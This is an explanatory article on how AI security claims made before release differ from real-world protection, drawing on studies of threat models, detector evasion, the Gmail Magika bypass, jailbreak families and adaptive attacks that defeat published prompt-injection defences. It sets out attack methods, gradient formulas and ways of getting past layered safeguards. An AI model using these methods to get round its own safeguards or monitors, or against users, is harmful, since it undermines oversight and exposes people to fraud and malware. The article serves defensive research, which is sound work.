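# The gap between the designed and the deployed security of AI systems

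## What a security claim about an AI system assumes

AI security concerns how AI systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. These systems include spam filters, the face checks that banks use at login, large language models (the programs behind chatbots), and AI agents, which are language models with tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, that let them act as well as answer. Developers test these systems before release and then make claims about them, such as that a filter catches a certain percentage of malicious files or that a chatbot will not help anyone break into a computer. Designed security is the protection these claims describe, under the assumptions and tests the developers used before release. Deployed security is the protection the system gives in use, against people who choose their own methods, targets, and number of attempts. The two differ whenever an assumption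 that held in the tests fails outside them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how much a security claim needs before anyone can rely on it. It works through an argument that a developer's safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a stated level. (A safeguard is any measure against misuse, from training a model to refuse to closing an abuser's account.) The paper starts from the difficulty of connecting real decisions to the results of large red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. If forty hired experts fail to break a chatbot in a week, the result directly covers only those experts and that week. Someone has to describe how a stranger with a year to spend differs from the experts before the result can be applied to that stranger.

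### The threat model

A security claim assumes a particular attacker, whom security engineers describe in a threat model. The description has four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it, and budget of time, money and attempts.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' goals into four groups: putting a system out of service, making it give wrong results, extracting private information from it and, for systems that generate text or images, bypassing the owner's restrictions on use. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and knows its internal workings, to black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only outputs. Access may be limited to sending queries, or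 may include editing a web page that the system will read later or altering the parameters of a model that its developer has published for download.

The attacker's budget is the part of a threat model that academic work most easily leaves out. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives goal, knowledge and capabilities as the standard parts and argues for adding cost, since nobody mounts an attack that costs more than it brings in. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this idea in 1975 as the "work factor". *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applies it to machine learning, arguing that because perfect security is usually out of reach, the designer should aim to make a small defensive effort require a disproportionately large effort from the attacker.

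An invented case shows what the four parts do. An online marketplace uses a classifier to block photographs of counterfeit handbags, and in tests it blocks 98 out of every 100. Suppose the attacker is a seller who wants to get one fake listed, knows nothing about the classifier, can only upload photographs, and loses the account after five blocked attempts. If each attempt is an independent draw, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵, a little under 10 per cent, and the marketplace might reasonably call that secure. Now let the same seller open new accounts freely and try 200 times. The chance becomes 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, about 98 per cent, although nobody has touched the classifier. (Real attempts are not independent. A seller who learns from each refusal does better than this, and one who keeps uploading the same picture does worse.)

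Changing the other parts has equally large effects. A seller with a copy of the classifier does not need spare accounts or patience, because she can test photographs at home and upload only one that she knows will pass. An attacker who wants a rival's genuine handbags taken down as fakes cares about the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks. The 98 per cent figure does not measure this, because it is the share of counterfeits that the classifier catches. For this reason, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines security only relative to an adversary's strength and access.

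### Four kinds of attack

Some attackers interfere with training data before a system exists. The four kinds of attack described here work on a finished system.

Evasion means changing an input so that a detector or classifier misjudges it, and it need not involve any mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of ID.me, an identity-verification service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

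Extraction means using a model's answers to copy the model or to recover its parameters, training data or the instructions its operator gave it. For example, a firm might send a hundred thousand sentences to a rival's paid translation service and train its own model on the translations. Each query may look exactly like an ordinary customer's.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a letter that would trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. Asking for the same letter as a prop in a stage play is a jailbreak if the chatbot then writes it.

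A prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI system reads, and that the system follows as if it were an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues, who call this "indirect" prompt injection, give the example of an email assistant that reads a hostile message and forwards some of its owner's mail to the attacker. They trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through one channel, so nothing in the format marks the owner's request as an instruction and the stranger's email as data. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a prompt injection is often an attack on the user.

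### One request through a deployed service

A commercial AI service puts several safeguards around its model. A user might ask a chatbot to look up a known flaw in server software and write a short program that checks whether a particular server has it. The request could easily come from a system administrator checking her own server or from an attacker checking someone else's.

The service first checks the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes defences against fraudulent sign-ups, along with warnings and account closures for repeated violations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds a graded response, in which the company's model Astra refuses a broader range of requests about computer intrusion from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. An account check can draw on history and patterns of activity, but it gives no direct evidence of what the user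 wants today or whether the person typing is the person who signed up. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) concluded from a red-team exercise at Microsoft that old-fashioned access control and permissions were still the most significant protection for machine-learning systems. That conclusion applies less well to a public chatbot, where almost anyone may open an account, than to a system inside a company.

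The text of the request then goes to an input classifier, a separate model that can block it. Anthropic runs several such classifiers at once, each for a particular type of harm, and they are Claude models with special prompts or training. When one flags a request, the service can add instructions that steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. The input classifier has only the request's text to work from, so it cannot determine who owns the server, and it classifies the request before the main model answers.

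The model comes next, and its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. It works from the whole conversation, so it can use an earlier remark that gives the burglar away, but it cannot check whether a claim about who owns the machine is true. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, which is why separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. Monitors that read text add delay and computation. Reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, takes less computation, and OpenAI added classifiers that do this with GPT-5.6, the model before Astra.

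To answer the question, the model calls a tool and fetches a web page about the flaw. What a tool can do depends on the permissions somebody gave it. The tool carries out a command with no record of whether it originated with the user or with text on a page. The page enters the model's input after the input classifier has run, so it goes unchecked unless the operator runs a further check on fetched material. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic gave itself the option of switching the tool off for accounts that show signs of misuse.

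An output classifier then examines the answer. It can catch a case that the input classifier missed, because a disguised request may still produce an openly harmful reply. It is of little use when each reply is harmless alone and the harm comes from combining them. Using several imperfect safeguards, all of which an attacker must get past, is called defence in depth, and its strength depends on the safeguards failing on different attacks. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, and one in ten if the same disguise defeats both. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection models can fail together with the models they monitor. The risk seems greatest when the two models are closely related.

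Finally, the service logs the exchange for later review. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses each account's summaries to find misuse that shows only in aggregate. This review covers more interactions than the other layers, but it happens after the user has received the model's output. It also depends on who holds the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a scheme under which business customers can keep monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until the scheme reaches them, eligible customers get "zero data retention" on two of Anthropic's recent models, which leaves Anthropic little to review.

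### Attacking the model and attacking the system around it

Research on attacks usually looks for inputs that a single model gets wrong. Evtimov and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, attacked whole machine-learning systems that were deployed to millions of users and to which they had full access. The flaws they found often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making any one model more accurate would not have fixed them. In the handbag marketplace, an equivalent flaw would be a rule that skips the photograph check whenever a text classifier has approved the description. Raising the photograph classifier's accuracy from 98 to 99.5 per cent would not stop a seller who writes descriptions that the text classifier approves.

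They also describe failures that spread from one model to another. When one model acts on another's output, an invalid input that the earlier model lets through takes the later one outside the range of data it can handle. A deliberate input of this kind could compromise the whole system, while one that was merely odd produced undefined behaviour that revealed information useful to an attacker.

Complexity also made attacks harder. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters, so Evtimov and colleagues recommend that systems stop answering early when someone sends several bad inputs. But known vulnerabilities stayed open for long periods because repairs were slow. Other code relied on the model's outputs following a certain pattern, and engineers sometimes had to keep an old version running beside the new one until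 they had enough fresh data. The team therefore prefers to leave the model alone and guard it with separate defences that engineers can replace quickly, similar to the classifiers around today's chatbots.

The paper describes one organisation's experience. It doesn't count the flaws or report success rates, and it predates the chatbot services, so it is good evidence that such flaws occur in mature products, but not of how common they are.

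### What designers take for granted

Most security claims about a released system rest on a few assumptions about the attacker. Perhaps the most basic is that the testers already know the attacker's method. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of jailbreak tests on computer intrusion, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure resistance to the jailbreaks in that set. Results against static attacks, which are fixed in advance, are weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks, which somebody designs or adjusts against a particular defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that defences against evasion have a history of looking good against weak attackers and then failing against stronger ones.

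Tests also assume that attackers make few attempts. A red team stops when its contract ends, and locking people out after repeated failures limits their attempts only if they cannot easily return under another name. The same NIST taxonomy cautions that evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could do.

Account checks, risk ratings and refusals all treat the user as the source of instructions and therefore as the possible culprit. If an instruction came from a web page or an email, the service has vetted the user instead of the person who wrote the instruction.

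A classifier that judges one conversation at a time depends on a harmful project looking harmful within a single conversation. An attacker can divide the work into innocuous-looking pieces and spread them over days or accounts. Anthropic has moved away from relying on this assumption by using account-level summaries, and OpenAI has done so by improving how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations.

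The last assumption is that the version tested is the version in use. Some of OpenAI's published scores for Astra's skill at exploiting software flaws come from a configuration for approved defensive work, and the company states that these scores do not reflect the default production setting. An evaluation also captures a system's weaknesses at only one moment, so further training or a newly invented attack can make its results out of date.

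Designers can also err in the other direction, by preparing for an attacker stronger than any they will meet. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that the hypothetical attacker in a threat model may have no bearing on real ones. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research is often too generous to the attacker. Sometimes this is deliberate, since a white-box test shows how a system fares in the worst case. Much of the academic literature on images assumes an attacker who can set every pixel the model receives, which Evtimov and colleagues think most real attackers cannot do. It also underestimates the attacker by requiring changes to be tiny, a limit no real attacker has to observe. The burden of overestimating attackers falls mostly on honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately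 intends, and warned that they would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

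## Evasion of detectors: what researchers assumed and what attackers do

Most research on evasion works on one mathematical problem. A classifier f takes an input x, such as a photograph or a file written as a list of numbers, and gives it the correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ y, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Researchers call x + δ an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and the change δ to the original input x is no larger than a limit ε. They might measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖, as the largest change to any single number in the input or as the count of numbers changed. For photographs, they set ε so low that a person sees no difference between x and x + δ.

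An attacker who knows the model's parameters has a quick way to find such a change. A developer trains a classifier by adjusting its parameters θ to lower the loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer for x moves away from the correct label. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that number increases. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, describe the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method:

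x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient and discards its steepness, so each number in the input moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, write each step as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))),

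where t counts the steps, α is the size of a step, and Clip pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

Small changes work because their effects add up. A spam filter might multiply each of 100 features by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, add the results, and block any message that scores above zero. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With only ten features, the same shifts would reduce it by 0.1.

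Some attacks don't need the model's parameters. Eykholt and colleagues describe attacks that estimate the gradient from a large number of scores, and others that use only the final decision and search for an input that flips it. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it, and hopes they work on the real one.

### What changes with spam, malware and network traffic

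Detectors of spam, phishing, malware and network intrusion do not fit this description well. The formula requires θ, which the operator of an intrusion detector has no reason to publish. elShehaby and Matrawy add that outsiders normally cannot query such a detector either, because it sits inside the organisation it protects. Attackers may get no feedback from which to estimate a gradient. If a connection fails, they may not learn whether the detector caught it, a human analyst caught it, or the network was down.

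The limit ε also loses most of its purpose. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that people don't judge malware by its appearance. A file with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it still does damage, and an attacker can rewrite the hidden comments in a web page without changing how the page looks.

On the other hand, the altered input has to work. A spammer's message, for example, must still persuade somebody to click. An image remains valid whichever pixels are changed, but changing the wrong byte in a document can leave a file that no program will open. Network features also depend on one another, so someone who sends more packets will usually change the total number of bytes and the duration as well.

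### Spam, phishing pages and a contest

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared research on evading detectors with the experience of companies that run them. The team included staff from Meta and from Norton's research group, and the paper's main text describes three cases.

At Facebook, the classifier that examines the content of a post is the last of four layers against spam. One of the earlier layers detects automation and blocks the rapid, repeated queries on which many black-box attacks depend. Another checks whether the person posting obtained the account or permission legitimately, since fake and compromised accounts are behind most abuse. A third detects behaviour that spammers find hard to avoid, such as acting much faster than ordinary users. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer stopped them, and the response to the same post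 can vary from a ban to a CAPTCHA to no immediate action. The layers also share information, so an account that looks possibly fake may be held to a slower posting rate. The paper is good evidence of what a spammer has to get past, but it gives no figures for how much spam gets through, so it doesn't show how often spammers fail.

A security company's phishing detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare the look of pages and find login forms, and it sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues took the 9,174 uncertain cases from July 2022 that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. They went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded had been uncertain for more ordinary reasons, such as a new company logo missing from the detector's training data.

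The 100 pages used simple tricks, and many combined several. Twenty-five restyled the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo and 20 had a cropped one. Sixteen left out the company's name and 13 showed no logo. A few pages misspelt words that the detector looks for, such as "Passwrd" for "Password". Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out gradients, because a blurred logo could in principle come from an optimiser or from guesswork, and only the phisher would know which.

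The third case is a public contest held in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had 42 days to alter them so that they looked the same on screen but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors, each of which returned a probability of phishing. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research papers often measure the effort of an attack by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners put in far less than the fourth team. But the winners were two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky who made their last submission on the final day, whereas one person working alone finished third after 12 days, and the fourth team probably automated most of its queries, with little human effort. The winners had planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily, but switched to careful manual changes when they saw how few queries the leader was using.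 A criminal who faced no limit on queries would have had no reason to switch.

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63 per cent used images for their tests, and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A fifth included experiments on real systems, and just over a quarter did not mention cost.

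The papers also disagreed about basic terms. One defined a black-box attacker as somebody with no knowledge of the model and no similar data, while another gave its black-box attacker pre-trained models for the same task. The two papers' success rates are therefore for very different attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues criticize the literature as a whole for studying one small part of the problem in great detail, but they do not call any of the papers wrong.

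### How much access outsiders have

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 practitioners whether outsiders could reach the training data, model, inputs and outputs of their AI systems. They then compared the answers with the access that papers assume for the six attacks researchers study most. The table gives the main results, with evasion split in two.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents reporting such access |
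|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: corrupting the training data to make the model less accurate | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor: planting a trigger in the training data for later use | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Parameters and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
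| Attribute inference: finding out a sensitive property of the training data | Parameters | 7.7% |

All six attacks are therefore possible against some targets, but the white-box access that the gradient formula requires is rare. Research also overestimated how many queries attackers could make and how much training data they could alter. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8 per cent of respondents reported. Most poisoning papers altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but fewer than 11 per cent of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it.

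Query access tended to be all or nothing. Of the respondents, 36.5 per cent allowed no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. An attack that takes 1,000 or even 100,000 queries is realistic against a system with no limit. Assuming that attackers can make many queries is too generous for the average system, but attackers can choose systems with looser limits.

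Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, personal contacts and professional groups. A quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the questions about access but still count in the percentages, so the true shares could be higher. More fundamentally, a survey of this kind records only the access that operators know they give. Almost half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned someone else's model. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and practise attacks on a model closely related to the deployed one, even though the operator would truthfully answer that the deployed model is private.

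### An attack on Gmail's malware detection

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, found a production system that gave attackers everything the formula requires. Scanning every email attachment with the best malware detectors would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware. If that finds nothing, further classifiers identify the file's type and send it to a scanner for that type. One of these classifiers is Magika, a small neural network that Google had published as open-source software with the same parameters that Gmail used.

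The team attacked Magika rather than the malware scanners. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, however large, in three blocks from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers adapted an algorithm that others had designed to attack language models, and used the gradient to choose which bytes to change and their new values.

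Researchers tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika could recognise. When the files did not have to open afterwards, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90 per cent of them. The researchers then tried seven common formats, changing only bytes that the program opening the file ignores or does not depend on, such as comments. They fooled Magika on 90 per cent of these files by changing 13 bytes, and on all of them when there was no limit on the number of bytes. Keeping the files working therefore took only about eight more bytes at the 90 per cent level, although this requirement looks like a serious obstacle to gradient attacks on malware detectors.

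These rates measure how often Magika misidentified a file's type, not how often malware reaches an inbox. For the whole pipeline, the paper reports one demonstration, in which the team emailed a malicious PDF to their own account with Gmail's permission. They chose a file that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to remove its extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. The message arrived and the file opened on a computer running Ubuntu, but many recipients would have had trouble opening an attachment with no extension. The demonstration proves that malware could reach an inbox this way, but it doesn't measure how much could have done so.

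The obvious fix is to keep the production parameters secret, and the team measured how much this helps. They trained another copy of Magika from a different random starting point and computed their attacks on that copy. With ten bytes changed, 35 per cent of the attacks transferred to the production model, compared with about 90 per cent when the team used the real parameters. But an attacker can train several copies and look for changes that fool all of them. As the number of copies grew, the success rate came close to that of attacks computed with the real parameters. Giving the secret model a different architecture made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

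The researchers therefore developed their own defence, and Google deployed it in Gmail. Against the new model, an attacker with large resources needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Gmail's version of Magika now differs from the public one.

That is a large improvement on 13 bytes and 90 per cent. The number of bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it is a poor guide to how much work an attacker has to do. Nasr and colleagues concede that a change of 100 bytes need not be more conspicuous than a change of ten. They also find that most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file, so an attacker has no obvious reason to stop at 50.

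### Whether detectors need robust models

A robust model is one that an attacker cannot easily push into errors. Developers usually build one through adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples and teach the model the correct answers to them. This takes a lot of computation and tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not use adversarial training.

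They support this with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes errors equally often on attacks and on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the expected cost per input is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p for the ordinary model and 1 − A + z for the robust one, so the robust model is better only if z < Ap. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, which keeps its accuracy above 94.05 per cent. This leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

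The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If an error caused by an attacker costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

(The paper's general equation is missing a factor of z in one term, although the special case z = Ap is right.) With the same values for accuracy and the share of attacks, but with r at 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. With r at 100, it can lose almost 48. Raff and colleagues accept that such ratios are realistic. A borrower who gets a loan through an honest mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. In a preprint of the same paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) set aside a class of "realistic" attacks against which a robust model is an important defence. Their claim is about most companies, and a bank's fraud detector or an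 email provider's malware filter could easily be among the exceptions.

Estimating p is harder than it looks, since attacks may be rare only because nobody has yet discovered that they work. Once somebody does, p rises, and a company that relies on last year's figure will underestimate it.

Eykholt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining the standards researchers apply. In their view, reviewers expect a defence to survive an attacker who knows everything about it and can query the model without limit, yet accept attacks with only a vague account of how anyone would carry them out. As a result, defenders work almost entirely on the model. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source toolbox for testing AI security either change the model or filter its inputs.

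Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to read one patient's file and makes other requests to cover it up. The published attack assumes that the attacker has the detection model's parameters. With the complete access log as well, the attacker hid the target request 77 per cent of the time and the covering requests every time. With 30 per cent of the log, these figures fell to 70 and 25 per cent. That share of the log is still about 24,700 requests a week, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Their estimate is somewhat low, since the attack also allows for requests that the doctor sees colleagues make. But their objection to assuming access to the parameters still holds, because anyone with enough access to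 obtain them could probably get around the detector altogether.

They also argue that attackers have to probe a system before attacking it, and that this probing looks quite different from normal use, so operators could stop many attacks before they begin. Facebook's check for automation works on this principle. Such a check would have done little for Gmail, because Nasr and colleagues could prepare their attack on a downloaded copy of the detector. They sent only a few samples through Gmail to confirm that it used the same version, too few for monitoring to pick up. Limiting access protects a detector only as long as attackers can't obtain its parameters or anything close to them.

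The other side of the dispute argues mainly that criminals use simple methods because those methods work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who asked in 2022 why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors. That was a sensible way to set priorities in 2022, but the argument holds only for a time, because each simple method that defenders block makes the remaining ones more attractive. Berlin added that the main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale pattern, rather than computing the adversarial example. Once built, such a tool costs little to reuse.

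The Gmail study supports this view up to a point. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, while misdirecting the file took only a handful of bytes, so the gradient attack may well have been the easier option. But the people who found it were experts in the field, and there is no sign that any criminal did the same. Nobody knows how to make Magika immune to adversarial examples, and Nasr and colleagues sought only to stop it being the weakest part of the system. Raff and colleagues could accept that aim without giving up much of their argument.

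elShehaby and Matrawy offer a cheaper alternative for intrusion detection. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks on one dataset of network traffic, and found that networks with fewer layers were harder to fool. So, down to about 30, were networks with fewer input features, as the arithmetic of the spam filter would predict. Their best design had a single hidden layer, 30 features and no special defence. At the largest ε they tried, which allowed each feature to move by half a standard deviation, attacks on it succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. Two deeper networks that had all 123 features and had gone through adversarial training did worse, with success rates above 50 and 60 per cent. The small network also did almost perfectly on ordinary traffic and took eight seconds to train.

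This result is weaker support for the view that adversarial training is unnecessary than it appears. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small network's resistance to its use of ReLU, a common function that outputs zero for any negative input. Its gradient there is also zero, which gives an attack that follows the gradient no direction in which to change the input. Eykholt and colleagues, citing earlier work by Athalye and others, note that defences that only hide the gradient are easy to get around. For instance, an attacker could compute the changes on a different network and transfer them. The benefit of using fewer features is more likely to last.

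The test also bears little resemblance to the attacks that elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect. They consider gradient attacks impractical against intrusion detectors and think that real attackers would make simple, blind changes to their traffic. Their experiments alter the features directly, without checking whether anybody could produce traffic with those features, and include no blind changes. The study shows that compute-intensive adversarial training can perform worse than a simple design in a laboratory test, but it provides little evidence of how either would perform against an intruder.

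It is hard to know whether criminals are using gradients. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The prediction looks badly wrong, although the database holds only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and the detector itself does not notice a successful evasion.

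The phishing study has the same limitation, because its 100 pages all came from those that the detector could not classify with confidence. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently classified as harmless and would never have reached an analyst. The sample therefore contains attacks that only partly worked, so it is unsurprising that crude tricks are common among them. A random sample of the pages that the detector confidently passed would be a better place to look for sophisticated attacks. Researchers would still need a way to tell an optimised change from a lucky guess, and Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could do this.

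## Jailbreaking: why defences that pass their tests fail against attackers who adapt

Unlike a spam filter, which only has to sort messages, a chatbot has to refuse some requests and fulfil the rest, and usually one model does both. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse requests that the developer considers harmful. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process.

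Wei and colleagues called one cause of safety training's failures "competing objectives". Training rewards the model for obeying harmless instructions and for continuing a text in a likely way, as well as for refusing. An attacker can therefore add harmless-looking instructions about the reply's form that rule out an ordinary refusal. The model must then either answer the harmful request or write something that the rest of its training strongly discourages. If it starts to answer, it will probably continue, because texts in its training data rarely begin helpfully and then suddenly turn into a refusal. To check that the added instructions were responsible, Wei and colleagues reversed their meaning, and GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any request in the set.

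The other weakness is "mismatched generalization". The text a model first learns from contains far more languages, notations and formats than the examples that teach it to refuse. The model may have learned an obscure notation from the web without ever seeing a refusal written in it, so it can understand a harmful request in that notation but hasn't learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models of spring 2023, using only text that an ordinary user could type. Their attacks succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, although the companies had used such requests to improve their models' refusals. When a further 317 requests were included, the attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the total. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, so these figures measure how often the models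 failed to refuse, not how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, whatever the model's size. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, so its refusal training has to cover more of them.

Most jailbreaks belong to a few families, and *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists role-play, obfuscation and multi-step manipulation among them. Reframing presents a forbidden request as part of something acceptable, such as fiction. Encoding rewrites the request in a form that the model can read but has rarely learned to refuse. Gradual escalation begins with innocent questions and approaches the forbidden one in small steps. Long-context attacks place hundreds of examples of harmful compliance before the request.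 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that these attacks became possible when models began to accept very long inputs.

### Testing against a fixed list

The designers of a new defence usually test it by running published jailbreaks against the defended model and reporting the attack success rate. These jailbreaks are older than the defence, so none of them was designed to get around it. Even a fall in the success rate from 60 per cent to 1 per cent therefore doesn't show how well the defence would stop a real attacker, who would start by finding out what it does.

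The list of test attacks may also resemble the examples that the designers used to build the defence. In most of machine learning, a system that has learned its examples too closely is still somewhat useful, because future cases will look roughly like past ones. A defence against jailbreaking can't rely on this, because attackers have every reason to make their attacks different from past ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes when attackers adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each one. Only two of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are for prompt injection, but their designers had tested them in much the same way.

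All of the attacks repeat four steps: propose candidate texts, score how close each comes to succeeding, keep the best, and revise them. The team ran this loop in four ways.

- Gradient attacks calculate which words to change, much like the attacks on image classifiers described earlier. Words can't move by tiny amounts as pixels can, which makes the method unreliable, and the team used it on only one defence.
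- In reinforcement learning, a language model plays the attacker. It makes five attempts in a session, seeing the reply and a score after each, and the team ran 32 sessions for each target. Training then adjusts the attacking model towards whatever scored well. This attacker also received the section of the defence's own paper that explains how it works.
- The search attack imitates evolution. One language model writes variations on the most promising earlier attempts, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the process can continue for 800 queries.
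- Finally, people wrote attacks by hand in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the best results of the automated methods. The results for the four filters come from tests in which the filters protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
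| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same, with agents in mind | 96% |
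| Filtering | Protect AI Detector | Classifier that flags suspicious text | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Classifier that flags suspicious text | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifier that flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input distracts a model from a hidden task | Over 80% |
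| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice with different requests and compares its actions | 95% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's, which was about as well as a model with no defence.)

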